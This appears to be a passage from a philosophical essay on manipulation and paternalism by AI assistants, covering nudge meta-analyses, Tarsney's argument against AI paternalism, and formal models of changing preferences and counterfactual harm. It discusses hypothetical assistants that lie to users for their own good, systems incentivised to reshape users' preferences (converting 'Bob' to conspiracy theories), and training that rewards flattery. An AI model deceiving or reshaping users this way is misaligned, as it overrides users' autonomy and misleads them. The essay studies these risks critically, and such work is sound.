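Framing is unavoidable in many choices, since a cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at eye level. But that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of an unavoidable influence. In the encyclopedia's example, a subway passenger who can't avoid bumping into people still mustn't deliberately bump his rival out of the door.

A defender might object that the rival is harmed, whereas a benevolent nudge helps its target. But suppose the passenger shoves a stranger out at a stop where he thinks the stranger would have a nicer afternoon. The crowding still doesn't excuse the shove, even if the stranger later agrees. The argument does support the more modest claim that if an employer must set some default rate, a sensible rate seems better than a random one. It doesn't apply to Case B, because nobody had to give Maya a deadline.

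The second premise is also true, at least of people in general, but it is less informative about any one person. A man who saves little because he is paying off an expensive loan may be making no mistake, though he looks just like a procrastinator in his employer's records. Knowing that someone is making a mistake is also not enough to know how to correct it. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes antipaternalists who think that findings about human error justify, at most, efforts to strengthen people's ability to choose well. The false deadline does not strengthen Maya's ability to choose well, because it uses her tendency to panic to offset her tendency to delay and reduces neither.

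The phrase "by their own standards" separates the defence from strong paternalism, and it means the influencer has to know the target's standards. Dung gives the example of a nudge that gets people to eat healthier food they like less. Their health improves, but whether their lives improve depends on how much they cared about the taste.

Steering also harms a person in one respect if autonomy is part of her good. Dworkin notes that some people believe we can't make anyone better off by infringing her autonomy, just as some believe that spending a lifetime in a machine that produces pleasant illusions couldn't be good for anyone. The belief about autonomy seems too strong for small interferences, since few people would say that a hidden reminder had seriously harmed them.

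Case B most clearly fails the premise that the target is free to refuse. Maya can decline to raise her contributions, but she has no chance to refuse the deception, and the lie hides the option she would probably have taken, which was to wait. A default that people can change with a one-page form satisfies the premise much better. Even there, the premise is in some tension with the rest of the defence. If a default changes behaviour mainly because people never get round to the form, it works because they don't use their freedom to refuse. Dung cites the worry that a nudge has to be effective to be worth using, but a very effective nudge may be hard to resist.

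So the argument gives reasonable support to disclosed defaults that people can easily change, but almost none to the false deadline, even though both are meant to help and may raise Maya's pension by the same amount.

### How much good nudges do

The size of the benefit matters if we have to weigh it against the interference. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. It found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (0.43 after corrections to the data), which researchers usually describe as small to medium. Dung notes that an effect of that size on intelligence would add about six and a half IQ points, which would be remarkable for an intervention as simple as moving the salad.

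Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averaging published studies tends to overstate it. Mertens and colleagues found moderate bias of this kind. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged it severe and reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined many statistical models of how publication might have distorted the results, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data. Because some studies reported several results, they also repeated the analysis using only the most precise estimate from each study.

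| Group of studies | Uncorrected effect | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure of the options, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Help with following through | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Financial decisions | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, and the most precise estimates slightly favoured an effect. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information nudges and for financial decisions, the group closest to Maya's. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the options.

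Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data much less favourably than Mertens and colleagues did. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as −0.01. It also objects to averaging the effects at all, because hundreds of different interventions can't all have the same effect and their average doesn't show what any one of them does. The blog Data Colada goes further, calling both the published and the corrected averages meaningless. Maier and colleagues partly agree, since they found that effects varied in every group except financial decisions, so some nudges may work well even where the average is near zero.

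Government trials avoid the problem of unpublished failures. Dung reports a comparison by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the results of every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run. In 126 randomised trials, nudges changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The government trials averaged about 10,000 participants, compared with fewer than 500 in the published ones.

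A wider review supports this. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled 269 earlier meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and "boosts", which train people to decide better. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Kaiser and colleagues add that even small effects can matter across a whole population.

Dung argues that weak effects make nudging harder to justify, because he thinks they usually reduce the benefit of a nudge more than they reduce the objection to it. A weaker nudge may be less manipulative, but if it is hidden, for example, its weakness does not make it any more transparent.

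Average effects support his view. Suppose an assistant gave 1,000 savers a false deadline and, like the nudges in the government trials, changed the behaviour of 1.4 percent of them. Fourteen people would save more, and the assistant would have lied to the other 986 without getting them to save more. Under the autonomy condition, it may not have manipulated most of the 986 if they dismissed the deadline, but anyone who objects to the lie itself would object to all 1,000 lies.

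Unlike a cafeteria shelf, a chatbot can answer Maya's questions and try a different approach when she hesitates, so these figures don't show how strongly it could steer her. They do show that good intentions and a plausible mechanism are poor evidence that people will benefit.

### Tarsney's argument against AI paternalism

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, considers a harm-based standard for AI systems, on which a statement is manipulative when it leads people to act against their own interests or the moral good. A system that obeyed this standard could exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise to people who are too short-sighted to care about the long-term ones. If we similarly judged deception by whether people end up believing what the evidence supports, the system could conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people keep believing,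 correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

Tarsney says that such standards would permit this behaviour and "perhaps even require" it. They could require it if an honest list of side effects would frighten someone out of a vaccination that is good for her. The honest list would then count as manipulative under these standards, because it would lead her to act against her interests.

He also argues that telling benign paternalism from malign manipulation requires controversial judgements about which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. Developers or regulators would make those judgements, so allowing AI paternalism would mean "optimizing AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers" or regulators. He takes no position on paternalism between humans, but thinks we shouldn't accept it from AI systems now or in the foreseeable future.

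The claim that a system might *have* to deceive people applies only to a definition on which harm alone makes influence manipulative. It doesn't apply to the interests condition, which makes harm necessary but not sufficient, so an honest list of side effects could be harmful without being manipulative. The claim that a system *may* deceive people for their own good does apply to the interests condition, because harmless deception doesn't count as manipulation and a rule against manipulation therefore doesn't forbid it. A company could close this gap with a separate rule against lying, but then only that rule, and not the rule against manipulation, would forbid the deception in Case B.

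Tarsney is less convincing when he says that paternalism is generally unnecessary where nobody disputes what is good for someone. Smoking is an exception. Many smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, as most people do, but they keep smoking because knowing this isn't enough to make them stop. Maya may be in a similar position if she fully intends to save and never does. In such cases an assistant could do real good without imposing controversial values.

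A teacher may tell a struggling pupil, "I am confident that you can master this material", without feeling any such confidence, and most of us don't object. Tarsney uses this example to explain why AI systems need stricter rules than people do. We expect such encouragement from teachers, so we discount it, and teachers aren't vastly more persuasive than the rest of us. An AI system could tailor its encouragement to each of millions of people at once, and they may come to trust it as blindly as Tarsney says he trusts his car's navigation app.

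The same scale strengthens the case for benevolent steering. A method that helps 14 people in 1,000 would help 14,000 in a million, and Dung finds it implausible that the usual objections to nudging always outweigh its benefits. He proposes a proportionality test, under which a nudge is permissible if its benefits are large enough and no less objectionable method would achieve them. Maya's assistant would rarely meet the second condition, because it can remind her every week, fill in the form for her and show her what another year's delay would cost, all without telling her anything false. A human adviser with ten minutes and a full waiting room has fewer alternatives, and so a stronger justification for nudging.

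### Influence that people ask for

Maya might have asked the assistant to keep her from putting things off. Students ask friends to hide their phones before an exam, and a smoker may ask an assistant to talk him out of every cigarette. Dworkin writes that any sensible view has to distinguish good done at people's request, or with their consent, from good "thrust upon them against their will". If the smoker has agreed, the second condition for paternalism isn't met. Tarsney's worry about developers' values is also much weaker, because the smoker chose the goal himself.

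An assistant can easily go beyond what the user requested, however. A smoker who asks to be nagged about quitting hasn't asked for invented test results. He could explicitly agree to lies as well, but if he knows the assistant may lie to him about his lungs, he will soon doubt its true warnings too. Under the autonomy condition, nagging he has asked for may well support his self-governance, since it helps him act on a decision he made calmly. A lie gives him a bad reason to act even if he has agreed to it, so a defender of the condition has to say whether an earlier decision can make up for a later impairment of his self-governance.

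The hardest case is when the user changes his mind. On Monday he tells the assistant to ignore his excuses, and on Friday night he tells it to leave him alone. If the assistant always follows Monday's instruction, he has given it more control than most people would knowingly give a piece of software, but if it always follows Friday's, the arrangement fails when he needs it. The assistant could ask on Monday how he wants to be able to cancel, for instance with a day's notice, and then stick to the answer. The later pressure would then be part of a plan whose terms he knew.

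Approval afterwards is different from consent. Suppose that at 65 Maya learns about the false deadline and is grateful. Her gratitude is some evidence that saving more suited her values, but the assistant did not have her permission when it lied, and she had no chance to refuse. Her gratitude may also depend on how her investments performed, so treating it as consent would make the lie's acceptability depend on luck. In some cases, the influence itself produces the approval. Her later view is most useful as guidance for the future. If she says, "Do that again whenever I dither", the assistant has something closer to consent for the next false deadline, although she may no longer believe such deadlines.

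We also shouldn't confuse either of these with the consent Maya *would* have given. Dworkin describes a contractualist defence of paternalism, on which interference is justified if we would all agree to it with suitable knowledge and motives. For example, we might agree to compulsory seat belts because we know that we neglect distant benefits. Such hypothetical agreement may justify a public rule that everyone can read, but it is a weaker excuse for an assistant that could have asked her, "Do you want me to push you on this?"

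### Correcting false beliefs

Suppose someone thinks a vaccine is far more dangerous than it is. If a chatbot shows him the evidence and he changes his mind because of it, this is rational persuasion, however annoyed he is. Arguing someone out of a false belief may still look paternalistic, especially if he was content with the belief and didn't ask for help.

When a chatbot moves a user towards a more accurate belief, the evidence it presented may not be the cause. The chatbot may have flattered the user, sounded like a doctor or worn them down with long answers. The cause doesn't matter under the interests condition as long as the user benefits, but it determines whether the autonomy condition is met. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some participants a chatbot that presents accurate evidence, and others one that is equally friendly, fluent and long-winded but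 presents none. If only the first changed people's minds, the evidence was probably the cause. A third version with invented evidence would show whether participants were assessing what they read or accepting anything that looked like a fact.

Accurate evidence can still mislead by omission, as in Tarsney's example of the hidden side effects. He also points out that an AI system might be so reliable that people accept its word without deliberating, which someone could describe as bypassing their reason. He thinks we should ask instead whether the system leads them to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. That test seems right for users who have good grounds for trusting the system, since we rely on doctors and timetables in the same way. It is less reassuring if they trust the system because of its warm manner.

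Tarsney also proposes using AI to correct other AI, through "defensive systems" that attach relevant context to misleading statements. He cites earlier work in which language models found flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. A note beside Maya's chat saying that she can raise her contributions at any time would correct the assistant's lie. It would also make her less likely to save more this week, so a system that chose notes only by their effect on her pension would leave this one out.

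A developer who writes rules for an assistant has to make the same choice. "Don't influence users in ways that harm them" allows the false deadline whenever the developer judges it harmless. "Don't deceive users, even to help them" forbids it without requiring an estimate of Maya's pension, but still allows an assistant to frighten her with accurate pictures of poverty. To cover those, the rule has to address how feelings relate to facts. It also needs a provision for requests, or it will treat the student who asked for nagging the same as Maya, who asked only how much to pay in.

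## When influence changes the preferences by which harm is judged

Maya wants the same things before and after she talks to the assistant, so we can ask whether the conversation left her with more or less of what she wants. But some influence changes what people want. The result may then be a harm by the person's old preferences and a benefit by the new ones, so anyone who applies the interests condition has to decide which preferences count.

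Suppose Omar likes quiet evenings with a book or a friend. A streaming service sends him notifications and starts each new episode automatically, and after some months he spends most evenings watching. By then his tastes have changed too. The table gives invented numbers for how much he values each kind of evening.

| | Quiet evening | Streaming | Effect of switching to streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
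| Old preferences | 10 | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| New preferences | 3 | 12 | 12 − 3 = +9 |

The switch is a loss of 6 by his old preferences and a gain of 9 by his new ones. If we give the old preferences a weight *w* and the new ones the remaining 1 − *w*, the overall effect is:

−6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 15*w*

This is negative only if *w* is greater than 9/15, or 0.6. With equal weights, the service has benefited Omar slightly, by 1.5 points, but when *w* is 0.7 it has harmed him by the same amount.

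The calculation assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If we doubled both of the new values, the gain would be 18 and the threshold would rise to 0.75. We can't determine the right scale from Omar's choices, because they show which evening he prefers at a given time, but not whether he enjoys streaming now more than he used to enjoy reading.

### Earlier preferences

Some apparent changes of preference are easy to deal with. In Case A, Maya wants the expensive fund only because she believes the deadline is real, and she would stop wanting it if someone told her the truth. Temporary changes are also fairly easy. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media at 1 pm, knowing that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty. By 1:31 he again thinks thirty minutes was too long, so there is little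 reason to judge the outcome by what he wanted in between. Omar's case is harder because his new tastes last, and he never returns to a view from which he regrets them.

Judging by his earlier preferences has the advantage that the streaming service had no part in forming them. But this standard would count a lot of education as harmful. Suppose a student who would rather play games takes a music course and comes to love Bach. By her earlier preferences, the course was a waste of time. One could reply that she also wanted to broaden her tastes. That may be true of someone who chose the course, but not of a child whose parents sent her.

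Earlier preferences can also be bad for the person who has them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that developers train on what a user, Charlie, initially wants. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same worry about whole societies, where widely used assistants could anchor people to values that are becoming obsolete.

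### Later preferences

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging nudges by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew explains the test, a nudge passes if the person nudged, after learning how it worked, is happy with both the influence and his decision. The influence on the music student would pass, and so would the influence on Omar if he is glad that the service got him hooked.

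The main objection is that successful indoctrination also passes the test. Pettigrew, drawing on work by L. A. Paul and Sunstein, imagines a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child so much that he is happy about the methods when he learns of them. Pettigrew concludes that influence incompatible with autonomy can pass the test. That seems right, but the example is less convincing if the test is meant to measure *harm*, since the man may be better off. A better counterexample is a cult that persuades someone to give up all his friends and be grateful for it.

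Opposite influences can also both pass the test. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) acknowledges that in some cases people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself produces their later preferences. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a reply about a patient called Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Any nudge that changes his decision then makes him better off by his own judgement, so the test can't help the doctor choose between them. The reply adds that it is a mistake to think the nudge changes Thomas's preferences. He may not have had a settled preference before the nudge, in which case his earlier preferences wouldn't help the doctor either.

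The test gives AI developers a bad incentive. A company that measures success by how satisfied users end up can improve its score by changing what satisfies them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because users come to want what serves the system's objectives, so the system then appears to serve them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. If soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage good habits, an assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might do that instead, leaving her satisfied but eating badly.

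### Transformative experience

Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes core parts of who someone is, including some of her central values. Becoming a parent is the usual example. A woman who values her friends and her volunteer work above family life may expect to put her child first once she has one. Which choice she prefers depends on whether she judges by her present values or the ones she would acquire. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul holds that there is no rational basis for such decisions.

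In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply the point to legal interventions. They argue that the choosers' own judgement gives no unique answer when the choice is transformative, because people might be happy either way. They add that welfarist criteria might settle the matter, but that there are serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared.

This is plausible for a choice between parenthood and a full life without children, but it could also protect the most thorough manipulators. If we couldn't call a change harmful once it had transformed someone's values, the cult would be safer from criticism than the streaming service. But when someone would be happy either way, only her own judgement fails to decide between the two lives, and one of them may still be worse for her by some other standard.

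Another response is to deny that the person's basic preferences have changed. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only her body has changed. Similarly, Omar may always have wanted to relax, and we could then ask whether streaming relaxes him more than reading did. Pettigrew doubts that this works for adoption, because it is hard to name an underlying aim that would count against having a child before the adoption and in favour of it afterwards.

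### Giving weight to both

Pettigrew prefers to combine the two sets of preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a blog post about his book of the same name, he proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values and basing each decision on a weighted average of their utilities, which are numbers representing how much each self values each outcome. A summary of the project from the University of Bristol compares this to pooling climate scientists' judgements about future sea level.

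Unlike the average used for Omar above, his counts a future self's view of an outcome only if that self would exist in that outcome. Without the streaming service, Omar would have kept his old tastes, so quiet evenings are worth 10. Streaming is worth 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*), or 12 − 8*w*, which is below 10 whenever *w* is greater than 0.25. With equal weights, the switch is now a loss of 2 instead of a gain of 1.5. The verdict on the streaming service therefore depends on the weights and on whether the value of quiet evenings should reflect tastes Omar would have only with the service.

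Pettigrew regards the choice of weights as the main problem. Weighting preferences by how long they last would favor permanent influence. If Omar had his old tastes for five years and keeps the new ones for forty-five, *w* is 0.1 and the switch counts as a benefit on either calculation. The comparison with climate scientists is also imperfect. The scientists are all estimating the same sea level, so their errors may cancel out, whereas Omar's old and new preferences are not estimates of the same thing. An influencer can also create the new preferences that are then given weight, whereas nobody can create more scientists to change the forecast.

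Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but they question whether a person's weights can be cleanly separated from his current utilities. When Omar originally valued streaming at 4, he may already have taken into account that he would come to enjoy it. Giving extra weight to his later enjoyment would then count that enjoyment twice.

### Preferences about preferences, and objective goods

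We could instead ask Omar which tastes he would prefer to have, but Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Before the notifications started, Omar might have hated the idea of becoming someone who streams all evening, and now he may think his old self was a snob. In Gorin's example of subliminal messages, the woman's higher-order preferences changed too. Pettigrew also asks why higher-order preferences should have priority. If someone loves streaming but wishes he didn't, he could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

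Objective goods avoid this problem, because changing Omar's mind about friendship or sleep doesn't change whether it is good for him. They work best in extreme cases such as the cult, where the person loses friends, money and education and gains little besides contentment. They are less helpful when the two lives contain different goods. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant motivates him to become a poet, he will hate being one. He gains achievement and loses happiness, so a list that contains both still needs weights. Someone also has to draw up the list, and if the developer does, Tarsney's worry about systems that promote their developers' values applies again.

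To avoid imposing a list of what is good for people, Thaler and Sunstein used people's own "purified" preferences, the ones left after removing errors, to correct their choices. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this conflicts with behavioural economics' own findings, since people don't have a stable ranking of their alternatives.

### Adaptive preferences

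People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made such adaptive preferences a standard topic in philosophy. They are a problem for anyone who measures harm by what people want now. If a woman whose society bars her from paid work comes to feel content at home, the ban does not seem to harm her by that measure. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take existing preferences at face value because unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk.

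But adapting can also be sensible, and Donald Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009. A runner with bad knees who learns to love swimming has lost little, and it would be perverse to discount his pleasure. So we can't dismiss what someone now wants just because he adapted to a restriction. It also seems to matter who imposed the restriction and whether he understood what was happening to him.

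An AI system could produce adaptive preferences without arguing for anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that cooks with a person in a video game. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups, which involves fetching plates, but she also cares about the team's score. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who enjoys handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup. Each time she delivers an onion, her taste for the task moves halfway towards the maximum, from 0 to 1/2, then to 3/4. A robot rewarded for her enjoyment at each moment therefore has an incentive to block the plates until she takes up onions.

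### A formal model of changing preferences

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, by adding a changeable state of the person, written θ. The reward for a step, *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), depends on θ as well as on the action *a* and the states *s* and *s*′ before and after it. An action can also change θ, and with it the standard for judging later actions.

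In principle, θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods, because current methods for learning what people want don't separate these from preferences. Maya's false belief about Friday would therefore count as a change in θ unless researchers modelled her beliefs separately.

In the model's main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob originally values being left alone at 10 per step and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 30, while exposing him each time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of his evaluations at each step will therefore convert him.

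Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change of preferences. A system that adds up momentary rewards and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average reward afterwards can exceed the best average available without it. Omar's service would have this incentive. If a single evening changed his tastes, streaming would earn 4 on the first evening and 12 on each evening after, and on the fifth evening its total would overtake the total from earning 10 every evening.

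They compare eight objectives that developers might give a system instead:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes the poet miserable |
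| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Still pushes the poet into poetry, and aims at no improvement beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Rules out helpful influence, such as teaching that changes tastes |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
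| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary chatbot training resembles the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after reading it. This may help explain why such training can reward flattery.

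ParetoUD, their own proposal, lets the system act only if every set of preferences the person could reach rates the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without making it worse for another. Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges, in which people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The streaming service fails ParetoUD because Omar's old preferences count the switch as a loss. The music course also fails if the student's old preferences count the course as a loss. ParetoUD identifies some influence that is safe to allow, but it doesn't show that everything it forbids is harmful.

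All these examples are deliberately simple and assume that we know everything the person could come to want. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, since the disagreement remains even with that knowledge. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product.

### How the new preferences came about

Diana, Bob's counterpart, is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want that, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases exactly the same numbers. Yet many people would condemn the system that converts Bob and at least consider allowing the one that nudges Diana. If both reactions are right, no formula that uses only the strength and order of someone's preferences can give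 the right answer in both cases.

The difference between Bob and Diana might lie in how they came by their new preferences, or in what they came to want, since exercise is healthy and conspiracy theories are mostly false. To separate the two explanations, suppose that a second Omar acquires the same taste for films from a friend, who takes him to good ones and explains what she likes about them. Both men go from 10 and 4 to 3 and 12. If we accept the new preferences of the man with the friend and reject those of the man with the notifications, the same switch is a gain of 9 for one and a loss of 6 for the other.

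Several recent papers distinguish between preferences in roughly this way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral judgements shift over time, holds that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes and may ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding their causes. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds the idea into a welfare function that depends on a person's autonomy as well as her consumption. He argues that satisfying an induced preference isn't equivalent in welfare to satisfying one the person formed herself.

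The contrast between induced and self-formed preferences is too sharp. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology, economics and sociology that people construct their preferences through interaction with tools, institutions and one another. The second Omar's friend influenced him too. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how preferences develop, so that the changes are, among other things, coherent, grounded in evidence and "bounded against manipulation". Limiting the size of the change wouldn't be enough, because a good teacher may change a student more than a propagandist does. We need to know whether the person could notice, understand and resist the influence, which is what defenders of the autonomy condition ask.

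On a preference theory of welfare, then, the interests condition can depend on the autonomy condition. When the old and new preferences disagree, we can't say whether the influence did harm until we know which preferences count, and that seems to depend partly on whether the person formed the new ones autonomously. But if the switch were a loss by both Omar's old and new preferences, we could call it a harm without asking how his tastes had changed. A hedonist would compare how much pleasure he gets from each life, and would reach the same verdict about both Omars. An objective-list theorist would also reach the same verdict about both, unless autonomy was on the list.

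Even where the dependence holds, the two conditions remain distinct. Suppose a smoker has wished for years to be free of his craving, and a hypnotist secretly removes it. If the secrecy damaged his self-governance, we may disregard his new preferences, but he is better off by his old ones. In that case his autonomy was harmed without harm to his interests, as in Case B.

We have to judge whether preferences are badly formed from facts such as whether the influencer lied. If we call them badly formed because manipulation produced them, a definition of manipulation in terms of harm becomes circular. Dworkin's requirement that people endorse their desires without manipulation was circular in the same way. We also have to examine the old preferences. Omar may have learned to love quiet evenings from a father who punished noise, and Bob may have been a conspiracy theorist before he used the system.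 If neither the old nor the new preferences were well formed, we have to judge harm by something other than preferences.

An evaluator who surveys someone's preferences twice therefore also needs to know what happened in between. Suppose Maya would rather travel than save, but after a year with her assistant she is a devoted saver with a large pension. Her answers to the two surveys could be the same whether the assistant discussed old age with her honestly or kept frightening her with invented stories of destitute pensioners, so the evaluator would have to read the conversations to find out which it did.

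## Estimating harm to interests from partial knowledge

An auditor can more easily tell whether an assistant harmed Maya if her preferences stay the same throughout. The auditor then needs to know what happened to her, what would have happened otherwise, and how she would compare the two. The comparison would be easy with a value model, which ranks every possible outcome as Maya would. No auditor has one, but much less information is sometimes enough to compare the two outcomes.

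### What would have happened otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a common philosophical definition of harm into a formula. On that definition, an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. The formula compares the actual outcome with what a chosen default action would have produced:

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*; *M*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

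- *h* is the harm.
- *a* is what the assistant did, and *ā* is the default action, such as saying nothing.
- *x* is the context, meaning circumstances that the action doesn't affect, such as Maya's age.
- *y* is the actual outcome, and *y*′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced.
- *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome under the default action, whatever it would have been.
- *U* is Maya's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her.
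- *M* is a causal model of how actions and circumstances lead to outcomes.
- P(…) is the probability that the default action would have led to *y*′, given what actually happened.
- max{0, …} counts a shortfall in full, but counts zero if the default action would have left her no better off.
- Σ adds up the results for every possible *y*′. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose we measure Maya's utility by her pension in thousands of pounds, and in Case A she ends up with 90. Given how the markets moved, there is a 70 percent chance that she would have had 100 without the assistant and a 30 percent chance that she would have had 80. The harm is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. The corresponding benefit is 0.3 × 10, or 3, so on balance she has lost 4.

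The probabilities depend on what actually happened, which matters in Case C, where Maya chooses a risky fund after honest advice. If the whole market crashed, her old fund would probably have fallen too, so only part of her loss counts as harm from the advice. Richens and colleagues make a similar point with an assistant that manages Alice's investment. If developers train the assistant to avoid variable returns, it will shrink or cancel her investment rather than make a trade that adds a certain $10, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. An auditor who added up clients' losses would make the same mistake by attributing the market's effects to the advice.

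Averages can also hide harm. In another of their examples, half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. But the first treatment kills nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it (10 percent of all patients). Similarly, two pension assistants could raise average savings by the same amount even if only one of them ruined some of its users.

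A trial can't fully separate such cases, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without treatment, but it can set an upper limit on the share of patients harmed. That share can't exceed the share who survive untreated (50 percent) or the share who die when treated (20 percent), so it is at most 20 percent. An auditor needs a causal model of how the treatments work to find the true figures of 0 and 10 percent.

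Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition that replaces the default action with a default level of utility. On their account, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one. In their example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine for a mild condition, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to the medicine. They say the doctor harmed the patient. If prescribing the standard medicine is the default action, the formula above gives zero harm, because it compares the prescription with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that here we should compare the medicine with no treatment, and the formula then gives a harm greater than zero.

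This reply works for the patient, but it makes the answer depend on which default the auditor picks. If an auditor compared every pension assistant with the industry's standard advice, no assistant that gave that advice would count as harmful, however bad the advice was. The rival definition needs a default too, since someone has to say what pension Maya could expect. A default action is probably more practical for an auditor, who can run a trial in which some savers get the default action.

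### When the auditor doesn't know what Maya wants

The formula also requires the auditor to know *U*. An auditor who doesn't can list the utility functions that Maya might plausibly have and calculate the result for each. The harm is certain if she is worse off under all of them and possible if she is worse off under only some.

Suppose that Maya's pension is in a fund with an expected return of 4 and a risk of 1, and the assistant gets her to switch to a promoted fund with a return of 6 and a risk of 5. The auditor assumes that her utility is return − *w* × risk, where *w* is how much she minds risk, but doesn't know *w*. The old fund is worth 4 − *w* to her and the promoted fund is worth 6 − 5*w*. The promoted fund is therefore worse by:

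(4 − *w*) − (6 − 5*w*) = 4*w* − 2

This is positive whenever *w* is greater than 0.5. The table also includes a case where the new fund is identical to the old one except for a fee that lowers the return by 0.5.

| The switch | What the auditor knows about *w* | How much worse the new fund is | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the promoted fund | Between 0.6 and 1 | 0.4 to 2 | Certain |
| To the promoted fund | Between 0.2 and 1 | −1.2 to 2 | Possible |
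| To the identical fund with a higher fee | Nothing | 0.5 | Certain |

In the last row, the auditor needs to know only that Maya prefers more money to less and that she gets nothing for the fee. Many real cases of bad financial advice may be like this, including Case A if the fund differs from a cheaper one only in its higher charges. In the first row, the auditor can be certain of harm but not of its size, which could matter if Maya wanted compensation.

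Whether harm counts as "certain" here depends on the list. An auditor would seldom find certain harm from a risky fund if the list included people who love risk, but would always find it if the list left out everyone with *w* below 0.5. The test resembles ParetoUD, which requires that an influence be approved under every set of preferences a person could come to have. But Maya has only one set of preferences here, and the list contains several because the auditor doesn't know which is hers.

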